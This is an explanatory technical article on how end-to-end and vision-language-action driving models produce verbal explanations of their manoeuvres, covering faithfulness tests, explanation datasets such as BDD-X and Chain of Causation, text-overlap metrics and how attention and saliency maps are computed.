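# How driving models explain their actions in words, and whether attention maps ground the explanations

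## What counts as an explanation of a driving decision

An explainable driving model is a neural network that steers a car or plans its path and gives a reason in words for what the car does, such as "the car slows down because the light is red". Early versions attached a sentence generator to a network that already drove. Most newer versions build on a large language model, and the same network produces both the words and the manoeuvre.

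In their review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) write that developers need explanations to find and fix malfunctions, users need them to judge how far to trust the car, and regulators and insurers need them to assess liability after an accident. An explanation that merely sounds right may be enough to reassure a passenger, but an engineer looking for a fault or anyone deciding who pays for a crash needs the actual cause of the manoeuvre.

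### From camera images to a planned path

Engineers long built self-driving software as a chain of separate parts, in which one part detects objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans a path. An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single network that turns sensor data into driving actions (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*). *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a small, clear example. Its network takes the four latest dashcam frames, each shrunk to 90 by 160 pixels, and sensor readings such as the car's speed, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. Other models output a trajectory, a list of the positions the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. The part of the model that produces either output is called the controller.

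Most controllers learn by imitation. Engineers record people driving, pair each moment of video with the driver's action at that moment, and adjust the network until its output matches those actions. The simplest form, which uses ordinary supervised learning on the recordings, is called behavioral cloning.

The recordings show that the driver braked but not why, and many things in the image coincide with braking. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the indicator is on. It drives badly on the road because the indicator comes on only after braking starts. The paper also cites results from a driving simulation built on a video game, where a network that received the car's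 past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without them but averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Both averages have a wide spread, but the difference is consistent with the dashboard example. Good imitation of human driving is therefore weak evidence that a controller brakes for the reasons people do.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA model, adds language to the inputs and usually to the outputs. Hu and colleagues write the arrangement as a = H(F(x)). The inputs x are camera images, the car's speed and steering, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text, and H is the component that turns F's internal representation into an action a. In Alpamayo 2 Super, a current model from the chip maker NVIDIA, F has 32 billion parameters and processes video from up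 to seven cameras along with the car's recent motion. A second component, with 2 billion parameters, converts F's internal representation into a trajectory. The model can also write a reasoning trace, a short text about what matters in the scene and what the car should do about it. The trajectory does not necessarily depend on this text, because the internal representation it comes from also contains a great deal of other information.

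### Description and justification

A driving explanation combines a description of what the car does ("the car slows down") with a justification that gives the reason ("because the light is red"). Kim and colleagues had annotators for their BDD-X dataset enter the two parts in separate boxes. Anyone with the speed log can check a description, but a justification is a claim about what went on inside the controller, so it needs different evidence.

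Kim and colleagues also divide explanations by where they come from. A rationalization justifies the behaviour after the fact, without access to the controller's internal state. An introspective explanation draws on that state or is constrained by it. In their own system, the rationalizing generator received the video and the controller's outputs, so its input indicated that the car was slowing. Only the introspective generators had access to the controller's attention map, the weights that the controller gives to different regions of the image.

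In one of their test clips, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front, and the introspective generators produced "because the car in front is moving slowly". But the rationalizing generator, working from the same video, produced "because it's turning to the right".

Even the introspective generators learned their phrasing from rationalizations, because the people who wrote the training sentences were watching videos of somebody else's driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect true statements of a controller's reasons to train on. An introspective explanation therefore uses some information from the controller's internals but may not report them correctly.

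### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the plausibility of a language model's explanation, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either one without the other. Their example of plausibility alone is a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations, much like the rationalizing generator above.

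They conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who rate explanations don't know how the model works, or they wouldn't need the explanation, so they can only report whether a reason seems sensible. Scoring a sentence against a human-written reference answer has the same defect, because it rewards the reason a person would have had.

A sensible explanation of a driving decision can easily be wrong. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes road tests on a closed site in which the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up zone. The experienced safety driver assumed the zone was the cause, but a display of the planner's internal readings pointed to the parked vehicles nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them, it set off again.

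Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so a critic can always find some input on which it fails. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### A red light and a braking car

Suppose a car approaches a red light at a junction, and the vehicle ahead is braking with its brake lights on. The car slows, and the model writes, "The car slows down because the light is red."

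The light is red and the car is slowing, so a passenger would not object to the sentence. But suppose that this controller, by imitating human drivers, learned to rely on the brake lights of the vehicle ahead and gives no weight to traffic signals. The sentence is then plausible but unfaithful. If the light at the next junction is red and there is no vehicle ahead, a passenger who believed the sentence would expect the car to stop, but it would not.

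The reverse also happens. Kenny and colleagues recorded a real car that stopped next to a traffic cone each time it passed. The safety driver blamed the cone. The planner's reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with a nearly identical pattern of speed and readings. The explanation "because it is approaching a stopped vehicle" is therefore wrong about the road, but the researchers call it causally faithful because the planner had matched the scene to past scenes with a stopped vehicle.

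Removing the cone shows that it did not cause the braking. The claim that the stopped-vehicle reading caused it rests on the planner's design, in which the score of each candidate path depends only on a small set of labelled readings. That reading very likely did produce the braking, but it is less certain how well the words "stopped vehicle" describe what it responds to. The labels are rough. In tests on held-out data, the average precision of the readings was 23%, which means that most detections were wrong.

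### Three questions and the tests that answer them

Cases like these call for three separate questions about any driving explanation.

1. Is the text true of the scene? A person or an object detector compares it with the image. The controller does not enter into it.
2. Does the text match the action? If the model writes "slows down", the planned speed should fall. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, run a check of this kind on steering, by comparing the stated direction, left or right, with the side on which the planned path ends.
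3. Did what the text names cause the action? Here comparison is not enough. Someone has to change the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed and measure whether the action changes, which is what researchers call an intervention.

The literature does not always distinguish between these. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, treat a trace that misdescribes the scene as unfaithful, so the phantom vehicle would fail their test but pass Kenny and colleagues' test. Foutter and colleagues are also stricter than most in another respect. They show that a model could write a trace that fits the scene, is coherent and agrees with the path, yet compute the path without using the text, so checking for consistency can catch bad explanations without proving that the rest are good.

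For a VLA model, the third question has two forms. A tester can remove the red light from the image, or leave the image alone and edit the sentence about the red light before the model computes its trajectory. If the trajectory changes only in the first test, the sentence named the right cause but did not affect the trajectory. Such a sentence might satisfy Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but it would not satisfy the strict definition of Foutter and colleagues, under which the text has to be a step on the way to the action. Manalu and colleagues run both kinds of test.

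Removing an object can fail to show that it matters if another object is enough to cause the same action. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that waits to turn left while two vehicles approach. If either vehicle is removed, the car still waits for the other, so a removal test would classify both as irrelevant. The red-light example has the same problem, and the table gives the outcomes there for three possible controllers.

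| Scene | Uses only the light | Uses only the brake lights | Slows for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light and braking vehicle | slows | slows | slows |
| Red light, no vehicle ahead | slows | keeps speed | slows |
| Braking vehicle, no red light | keeps speed | slows | slows |
| Neither | keeps speed | keeps speed | keeps speed |

Suppose a car slows in a scene with a red light and a braking vehicle ahead, and the explanation given is "because the light is red." If a tester deletes only the red light, the car still slows whether its controller uses only the brake lights or slows for either cue. The explanation is unfaithful for the first controller and incomplete for the second. To tell them apart, the tester needs a scene with the red light and no vehicle, where only the second controller would slow.

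Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. This is easy with their planner, which takes a list of objects as input, but harder with a controller that takes camera images, because someone has to edit the images convincingly. The method also shows only what effect each object can have on its own. When either of two causes would be enough to stop the car, there may be no fact about which one stopped it.

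### Measuring how far a path has moved

Interventions on a planned path need a measure of change, and researchers have borrowed two from the scoring of driving models. Both compare two trajectories position by position. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between corresponding positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the last two:

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

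FDE = d_N

where dᵢ is the straight-line distance between the two trajectories at position i, and N is the number of positions.

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a red light. Its planned trajectory puts it 9, 16 and 20 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. A tester removes the light and a braking vehicle from the images, and the new plan continues straight to 10, 20 and 30 metres. The two plans are 1, 4 and 10 metres apart at those times, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 15 / 3 = 5 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 10 metres.

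Researchers usually use ADE and FDE to compare a model's plan with an expert driver's path, as Foutter and colleagues do. If the human driver in this example reached 9, 15 and 18 metres, the original plan would have an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 2 metres, and lower values would be better. In a test of faithfulness, both trajectories come from the same model, so the "error" measures how much the plan changed and doesn't imply that either plan is wrong. Manalu and colleagues make this point about their own use of the two measures. Removing a true cause should then produce a large value, and a value near zero after removing the stated cause is a warning that the explanation may be unfaithful.

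Lusvarghi and colleagues use ADE in this second way. When a car approached a junction at 50 km/h, a vehicle about to turn across its path shifted the car's five-second plan by 6.1 metres on average. A vehicle that stopped to give way did not shift the plan at all, although human annotators in an earlier dataset had marked such a vehicle as important.

Foutter and colleagues report forward and sideways displacement separately rather than as a single figure, because half a metre sideways can put a wheel over the line, while half a metre forwards hardly matters on an open road. Some models also draw their trajectories partly at random, so two runs on the same images can differ. Manalu and colleagues therefore fix the random seed. For comparison, they also measure how far each model's path moves when they blank all its cameras. The average displacement was between 2.4 and 3.3 metres for the four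 models they tested.

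## Datasets that pair driving video with stated reasons

To learn to write explanations, a driving model needs recordings that pair each manoeuvre with a written reason, which researchers call a label. The label is usually written by a stranger who watched the video afterwards. One recent dataset contains the drivers' own accounts, and in some of the largest a language model wrote most of the text. A label is limited as evidence by what its writer could see, and this limits what a model can learn from it.

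### BDD-X

Kim and colleagues built BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation) from 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, mostly in cities. The videos last about 40 seconds each and total more than 77 hours. They contain about 26,000 annotated actions, or three to four per video.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the labels. Kim and colleagues picked workers who knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test, and inspected some of the work by hand. Each worker had to imagine being a driving instructor, mark when each action began and ended, and type what the driver was doing into one box and why into another. One pair is "The car pulls over to the left side of the street" and "to avoid a large pothole on the right".

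The workers watched footage from a camera behind the front mirror, which showed the road ahead but not the traffic behind the car. Nobody told them where the driver was going. Some of their justifications go beyond the footage. One worker explained a stop beside a row of parked cars with "since there is no where available to park", which assumes that the driver wanted to park. Workers could also wind the video forward before they answered, so the justification "because it is about to merge with the busy highway" may rest on footage from after the car slowed down.

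Kim and colleagues argue that such rationalizations still reflect the typical causes of human driving. For example, a right-turn sign in the video explains the right turn whatever the driver was thinking. This defence is fair when the scene has one obvious cause, but weaker at a junction with a red light and a braking car, because the footage does not show which of them the driver reacted to.

Researchers still use BDD-X, though not always the same version. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations, uses a preprocessed set of 16,392 examples, with each action and its reason merged into one text. *H-MBA* (2025), which presents a model for understanding driving video, reports around 29,000 clips. Scores from different papers may therefore be based on different examples.

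### BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr

Two people rarely explain the same event in the same words, so researchers need a measure of how close two sentences are. Most use BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, which come from machine translation and image captioning. All three compare a candidate sentence with a reference sentence that a person wrote.

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The usual version, BLEU-4, is

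BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B equals 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, in which case B drops below 1 as a penalty.

METEOR matches single words and also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. P is the matched share of the candidate's words, and R is the matched share of the reference's words. In its original form the score is

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (c/m)³)

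where m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form. The first factor gives R nine times the weight of P, and the second lowers the score if the matches are scattered.

CIDEr compares n-grams of one to four words, as BLEU does, but gives more weight to n-grams that are rarer in the dataset's reference sentences. A match on "school bus" therefore counts for much more than a match on "because the". The score is the average cosine similarity between the weighted n-grams of the generated and reference sentences. Reported scores often exceed 100 because the usual software multiplies the similarity by ten and authors then multiply the result by a hundred.

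Suppose a car stops at a red light and the reference explanation is "because there is a red light at the intersection". A model generates "because there is a stop sign at the intersection", although there is no stop sign. The two sentences share 7 of 9 words, 5 of 8 word pairs, 3 of 7 three-word sequences and 1 of 6 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU-4 of 0.43. The METEOR score is 0.77. Another model generates "since the signal has not turned green yet", which is correct. It shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its BLEU-4 is 0 and its METEOR is about 0.06.

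CIDEr's weights should give only limited help here. They favor rarer, more informative phrases, such as "red light" over "there is a", but red lights are very common in BDD-X. In the word counts that Kim and colleagues published for the justifications, "light" occurs 6,116 times, "red" 3,979 times and "intersection" 1,513 times. Among single words, the shared word "intersection" would therefore carry more weight than "red" or "light", which name the cause.

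*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model and the dataset behind its reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers reject all three measures for judging reasons because, they write, the scores capture only shallow similarity between texts and miss the causal reasoning. *nuReasoning* (2026), a newer dataset and benchmark, keeps measures of word overlap only as a supplement.

### How far two BDD-X annotators agree

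Kim and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 998 training videos. In 72% of these videos, the two workers' action counts differed by less than three. To compare the timing, the researchers took the time that both workers' intervals covered and divided it by the time that at least one covered. If one worker marks seconds 10 to 20 and the other marks seconds 12 to 22, the overlap is 8 / 12, or 0.67. The average overlap was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

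Where the overlap was above 0.5, the researchers compared the two workers' sentences using CIDEr. The descriptions scored 142.60 and the justifications 97.49, compared with 39.40 and 28.39 for random pairs. The workers agreed far more than chance would produce, but they agreed more on what the car did than on why.

A stricter comparison used 165 clips for which both workers had written identical descriptions, such as "the car slows down". Their justifications had a CIDEr score of 200.72. Justifications taken from a different video with the same description still scored 136.72. Someone who had read the description but never seen the clip could therefore get about two thirds of the score, because a handful of reasons account for most stops and starts. A model can exploit the same pattern, so a respectable CIDEr score on BDD-X doesn't show that it used the video.

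Also, high agreement shows only that the two workers made similar guesses, since both watched the same footage and neither knew anything about the driver.

### Checklists, advice and marked objects

In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced the free-text reasons of earlier datasets with a checklist. Their dataset, BDD-OIA, has 22,924 five-second clips of busy scenes, each with more than five vehicles and at least five pedestrians or cyclists. Mechanical Turk workers labelled each clip by choosing from 4 actions and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green" or "solid line on the left". A model's explanation is then a set of 21 yes-or-no answers, which anyone can score without comparing wording.

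BDD-OIA labels cover every action that is possible in the scene, whether or not the driver took it. A clip can have both "stop" and "change to the left lane" as labels, and many of the reasons explain why the car cannot change lanes. Xu and colleagues labeled clips this way because recording only the driver's choice would falsely suggest that nothing else was possible. The labels therefore describe the options in a scene but don't explain why the driver braked.

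The labels also need cleaning. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports that 11,300 images, about half the number of clips, remained after removing duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations. Some models also receive less information than the annotators had. The model in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses only the last frame of each clip, which doesn't show whether the car ahead is braking hard or has been standing for a while.

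The Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD) contains instructions for a driver. Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, showed annotators clips of about 20 seconds from the San Francisco Bay Area. Acting as driving instructors, the annotators wrote what the driver was doing and, separately, what the driver should pay attention to. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions of driving as commands, so "The driver went straight and stopped at an intersection" became "Go straight and stop at an intersection". The attention notes can direct a model to look at a pedestrian with a stroller, for example, without stating that the pedestrian was the reason for the stop.

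DRAMA and Rank2Tell link their text to locations in the image. In DRAMA, annotators drew a box around an important object and wrote a caption about the risk it posed. *CoRE* (2026), which presents a method for finding the sources of risk in driving videos, uses these boxes to test whether a model can locate the object. Rank2Tell's annotators also ranked the objects. According to *doScenes* (2024), a dataset of spoken-style driving instructions, the ranking reflects relevance to safety and traffic rules and covers only selected frames of each video. These labels allow a direct test of grounding, such as checking whether a model that gives a pedestrian as its reason can also locate the pedestrian. However, they record what an observer considered important, which may not be what the driver braked for.

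Software produced some or all of the text in LingoQA, DriveLM and CoVLA. LingoQA consists of questions and answers about driving video, and has its own automatic judge that scores answers. DriveLM links its questions in a graph, from what is in the scene to what will happen next to what the car should do. CoVLA has automatically generated captions. The sizes of these three in the table come from a comparison in *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

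| Dataset | Size | Who produced the text | Form of the label | Ties its words to marked objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | 6,984 videos, about 26,000 actions | crowd workers | description and justification | no |
| BDD-OIA | 22,924 clips | crowd workers | 4 actions, 21 fixed reasons | no |
| HAD | 5,675 clips, over 32 hours | human annotators | advice on action and attention | no |
| DRAMA | 17,785 two-second scenarios | human annotators | caption about a risk | yes, with boxes |
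| Rank2Tell | selected frames of traffic videos | human annotators | ranking and captions | yes |
| LingoQA | about 420,000 question-answer pairs | people and a GPT model | questions and answers | no |
| DriveLM | about 1.6 million question-answer pairs | software and people | linked questions and answers | yes, for key objects |
| CoVLA | 10,000 scenes, about 83 hours | software | free-text captions | no |

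### Drivers' own reasons

Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues made NARRATE to find out how drivers explain their own decisions. Thirty-five people, five of them driving instructors, each drove for about 40 minutes along a fixed route in Brisbane. A researcher in the front seat asked for reasons only when a manoeuvre was complete and it was safe to talk. An engineer in the back flagged other events. After the drive, the participants watched 15-second clips of these events and answered questions about what they had done, why, what they had noticed and what could have happened otherwise.

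The dataset has 2,050 events, 333 of which have explanations from both the drive and the interview. The interview explanations are longer, with a median of 19 words, compared with 13 for those from the drive. About 9% of the events concern actions the driver did not take, such as stopping or changing lanes, which an outside observer could easily overlook.

In one example from the paper, the driver slows for an amber light, partly "because there was a car close behind me that might not stop in time". A BDD-X worker watching the video could not have given this reason, because the camera faced forwards.

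Even so, a driver's account comes after the action, and memory can fail. The researchers discarded some events because the participant could not recall them. The dataset is also small and covers a single daytime route. When Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues trained text generators on it, the best BLEU-4 score was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the low score partly to the many valid ways of explaining one event, which is a problem for measures based on word overlap. Their generators also received no video, only an action label, a context category and the car's motion, so the result is weak evidence of what a full driving model could achieve.

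### Where drivers look

Eye tracking can show where a driver looked even if the driver doesn't mention it. In *Where, What, Why*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) combined four existing collections of gaze recordings into the W³DA dataset. Its 69,980 samples come from 3,548 video scenes and cover normal driving, dangerous situations and accidents. Each sample pairs a map of where people looked with text about what they looked at and why.

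Only the attention map comes from the people whose eyes were tracked. Drivers' gaze hardly changes for long stretches on a quiet road, so Zhou and colleagues first selected moments when the scene or the gaze shifted. They then masked each image to bring out the regions that had drawn attention and gave it to Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial vision-language model, along with the weather, the type of scene and the driving behaviour. They asked the model to count the regions, name what was in each and suggest why a driver would look there. The suggested reasons, which average about 24 words, are the model's guesses. Human experts who were not in the car corrected all of the model's output.

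A gaze map records where a person's eyes pointed, which is not always where their attention was. People can notice a red light from the corner of an eye, or look straight at a billboard while thinking about something else. A network's attention map looks similar, with bright patches over a road scene, but the network receives the whole image at once, and the map shows only how it weights the different regions.

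Kim, Misu and colleagues report that controllers trained to imitate drivers pay too little attention to pedestrians, because a stop light or an intersection predicts the driver's behaviour better. A careful driver would still look at the pedestrian. Training a network on gaze recordings could make its attention maps match where drivers look, but a separate test would still be needed to show that the pedestrian affects the steering or braking.

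### Chain of Causation and machine-written reasons

NVIDIA's Chain of Causation dataset has 700,000 video segments with reasoning traces, which the company used to train its Alpamayo-R1 model. People cannot write reasons for that many segments, so a language model drafted most of the reasons, and NVIDIA expects to have human-verified labels for roughly a tenth of the segments.

The procedure is a response to three faults that NVIDIA's researchers found in earlier datasets, including DRAMA and CoVLA. Some labels, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to correspond to a manoeuvre. Others named facts with no bearing on the decision, such as sunny weather. Still others cited events that happened after the decision. For example, if a car slows for a speed bump and a pedestrian then steps into the road, an annotator who has seen the whole clip may write "because a pedestrian is crossing".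 A model trained on this sentence receives only the video up to the braking, so it learns to name a pedestrian that it cannot see.

Labelling starts with simple rules that select 20-second clips in which the car makes a clear decision, such as stopping for a light or moving over to pass an obstacle. The next step is to find the keyframe, the moment just before the decision, which is usually half a second before the car begins to brake or move sideways. If the car stops for a traffic light, the keyframe is either that moment or the moment the light changes, whichever is later.

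A human annotator then works in two stages:

1. From the two seconds before the keyframe, the annotator lists whatever might influence the decision, such as a vehicle, a traffic light, the shape of the road or the planned route.
2. With the following six seconds also available, the annotator discards the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe. Otherwise the annotator picks the car's first decision from a fixed list of 15, with at most one for speed and one for steering, and writes a short text that links it to causes from the first stage.

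The labelling tool separates the earlier and later parts of the video. In the speed-bump example, the pedestrian appears only in the later part, so the annotator is not allowed to cite the pedestrian as a cause. The later part is still useful because it shows what the car did.

A second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors also check 10% to 20% of them. They use a checklist to reject labels with circular reasoning or missing causes. Under the same checklist, annotators prefer the immediate cause, so if a car stops behind another car in a queue at a red light, the label should name the car ahead. This rule makes labels consistent, but the video doesn't show which cause the driver responded to. A driver who saw the red light from far away and had already decided to stop would get the same label.

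For the rest of the data, software finds the keyframes by detecting changes in the car's motion, such as braking after a steady speed. A vision-language model such as GPT-5 then receives video at two frames per second, along with the car's path and speed. It is prompted to take causes from the first two seconds, identify the decision from the next six, and keep only the causes that directly influenced that decision. Here the ban on using later events as causes depends on the prompt, which the model may not always follow.

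To check the machine-written labels, NVIDIA's researchers assembled 2,000 samples and had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on the link between cause and effect. The same kind of model wrote and graded the labels, so the grader may have missed mistakes typical of such models, though its agreement with the human evaluators makes this less worrying. Both GPT-5 and the evaluators judged whether a reason fits the recorded scene and manoeuvre, which tests only whether the reason is plausible.

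NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that some machine-written labels give the wrong causes, but argue that the labels are still useful for training at scale. NVIDIA has released a subset of the data it used to train and evaluate the model. The nuReasoning dataset also centres each clip on a keyframe at which a decision matters, and adds labels for counterfactual reasoning about what would happen if the situation or the action were different.

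### The same label for every controller

None of these datasets records what a driving network computed. Each label explains a recorded drive, and the network later trained on that label was not driving the car. If the two controllers from the earlier red-light example, one using only the light and the other only the brake lights, trained on the same clip, both would learn to write "because the light is red", which would be false for the second. Neither a more careful annotator nor the driver could fix this, because the two controllers come to differ only in training, after the label is written.

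## How attention and saliency maps are computed, and what they show

Many driving explanations come with a heat map, a camera image with bright patches over the regions that supposedly mattered. The heat map may be an attention map, which shows the controller's attention weights, or a saliency map, which comes from a separate calculation on a trained network, with or without attention. How much a bright patch over a traffic light supports the explanation "because the light is red" depends on what the brightness measures.

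### Soft attention, step by step

In Kim and colleagues' controller, a convolutional network turns the camera frames into a grid of 12 rows and 20 columns. Each of the 240 cells holds a feature vector, 64 numbers that encode what the network has extracted from that part of the image. The vector of cell i is written xᵢ.

A further layer gives each cell a score eᵢ. It computes the scores from the feature vectors and from the controller's memory of earlier frames. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

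αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e_L))

where L is the number of cells. Every weight is positive, and together they sum to one. Enlarged to the size of the image, these weights are the attention map. The controller uses them to combine the feature vectors:

y = Σ αᵢxᵢ

The sum y is a single list of 64 numbers. The controller uses y and its own memory to compute the acceleration and the change of course.

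The scoring layer learns along with the rest of the network, without labels for which regions deserve a high weight. Training favors attention weights that bring the network's output closer to the human driver's. This attention is called "soft" because every cell keeps some weight. "Hard" attention picks some cells and discards the others, but it needs a more difficult training method.

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an earlier controller that predicts only steering. It has 200 cells and lays the weighted vectors end to end in a list of 12,800 numbers instead of adding them. This preserves each vector's position, and Kim and Canny found that it made the predictions significantly more accurate.

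### A region with most of the weight and no effect

Suppose an image has only three regions, each with a feature vector of two numbers. The first number responds to greenery and the second to brake lights.

| Region | Weight α | Feature vector x | Weighted vector αx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge beside the road | 0.6 | (5, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Car ahead, braking | 0.3 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.9) |
| Second car, further ahead | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
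| Sum y | 1.0 | | (3, 1) |

Suppose also that braking strength equals the second number in y and doesn't depend on the first. The car then brakes with strength 1, of which 0.9 comes from the car ahead and 0.1 from the second car. The hedge adds nothing to the braking, even though it is the brightest part of the attention map.

A feature vector's contribution to the output depends on its attention weight and on what the later layers do with it. The map shows only the weight. In a real controller the later layers are non-linear, so nobody can read the contributions off a table like this one.

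The hedge has an indirect effect, because the weights must sum to one. If the hedge disappeared and the two cars kept their scores, their weights would rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and braking would rise from 1 to 2.5. If a tester instead set the hedge's weight to zero and kept the other two weights the same, braking would stay at 1. Both are reasonable ways to remove a region, but only the first shows that the hedge affects braking.

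### Whether dark regions can affect the output

Kim and colleagues write that image areas inside the attended region may affect the output and that those outside it "cannot". This would be true of hard attention, but soft attention gives some weight even to regions that look dark on the map, because the exponential function never returns zero. In the example, if the second car's feature vector were (0, 20), it would add 2 to the braking with a weight of only 0.1.

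The cells also cover overlapping parts of the image. Kim and colleagues took their five convolutional layers from an early NVIDIA steering network. The first three layers use 5-by-5 filters and each halve the resolution, and the last two use 3-by-3 filters. With these sizes, each feature vector can depend on a window of 61 by 61 pixels, about a quarter of the 90-by-160 image, although pixels near the centre usually count for more. The map shows the same cell as a patch about 8 pixels wide, so a bright patch over a traffic light may carry information about the car below it.

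Finally, each weight depends on the whole image, because the scoring layer receives all the feature vectors and each weight is a share of a total. An object in a dark region of the map can therefore change the weights everywhere else. The controller also has memory, so a pedestrian who had a high weight a second ago can still affect the braking now, even if the current map shows nothing there.

The claim is thus at best an approximation, and it is less accurate when the weights are spread over many cells, as they often are. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) describes adding plain soft attention to the driving network ChauffeurNet, and calls the resulting maps "vague and verbose".

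### Causal filtering

Kim and Canny did not trust the raw map either. They point out that an attention layer has to pass on anything that might be important, so it gives weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Later layers then determine whether a sign is there. To find the regions that really influence steering, they added a filter:

1. The program enlarges the attention map to the size of the image and smooths it.
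2. It scatters 500 points over the map at random, with more of them where the weights are high. Time serves as a third dimension, so that points from consecutive frames can belong together.
3. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together into "blobs" and discards isolated ones.
4. The program draws an outline around a blob and sets all the pixels inside it to zero.
5. It runs the controller on the masked image. If the steering prediction gets worse, the blob stays on the map. Otherwise the program deletes it, and it then tests the next blob.

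On two sets of driving video, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, so most of the patches that a viewer of the raw map would have taken as reasons had no measurable effect when masked. Kim and colleagues later cited this result as a reduction of about 60% in "hot" attention pixels, but the original paper counted blobs. Because blobs vary in size, the share of pixels could be different.

The filter detects only drops in accuracy, measured against the human driver, so it can miss a region whose removal brings the steering closer to the human's. Such regions may be common. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased single objects from images given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 model, and in 49.3% of cases the model's best trajectory moved closer to the human driver's path. A patch of zeroed pixels is also unlike anything in the training video, so the controller may react to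 the patch itself. And because the filter masks one blob at a time, it can miss causes when each is sufficient on its own, as with the red light and the brake lights in the earlier example.

Kim and Canny also describe the masking inconsistently. In their introduction, they say it sets attention weights to zero, but in their method section they say it sets pixels to zero. The choice can change the result, as the hedge showed.

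Most of the video came from highways in clear daytime weather, and Kim and Canny excluded frames in which the car was moving at less than 1 metre per second. Their percentages therefore apply to steering, not to stopping at lights. Kim and colleagues' own controller does brake, but they left causal filtering of it to future work, so the attention maps behind their written explanations are unfiltered.

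### VisualBackProp and gradient maps

Saliency methods need no attention layer. *VisualBackProp* (2016) presents one first developed for steering networks. A convolutional layer outputs many channels, each a grid of responses to one learned pattern. *Deep Steering* (2017), which applies the method to a steering model, describes the steps. The program averages the channels in each layer to get one map per layer. Starting from the deepest layer, it enlarges the map to the size of the one below, multiplies the two cell by cell and adds the lower map to the product. It repeats this with each result down to the first layer, where the map is fine enough to lay over the image. A region is bright in the final map if layers throughout the network respond strongly there.

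The calculation takes less time than running the network, so it can run in real time as the car drives. NVIDIA used this kind of map to find what it called the salient objects for PilotNet, its steering network. According to *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), one purpose was to build trust that the system responds to the essential cues.

However, these steps don't use the steering angle or the layers that turn the final features into a command, so a controller that outputs both steering and acceleration would get the same map for both. VisualBackProp shows where the convolutional layers are active, which is weaker evidence than a map of what influenced the steering.

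Gradient maps start from the output. For each pixel p, the program computes the derivative ∂a/∂p, the rate at which the action a changes when the pixel changes slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, produces a coarser map that is easier to read. It averages the gradients over each channel of a late convolutional layer, then adds up the channels, weighted by these averages.

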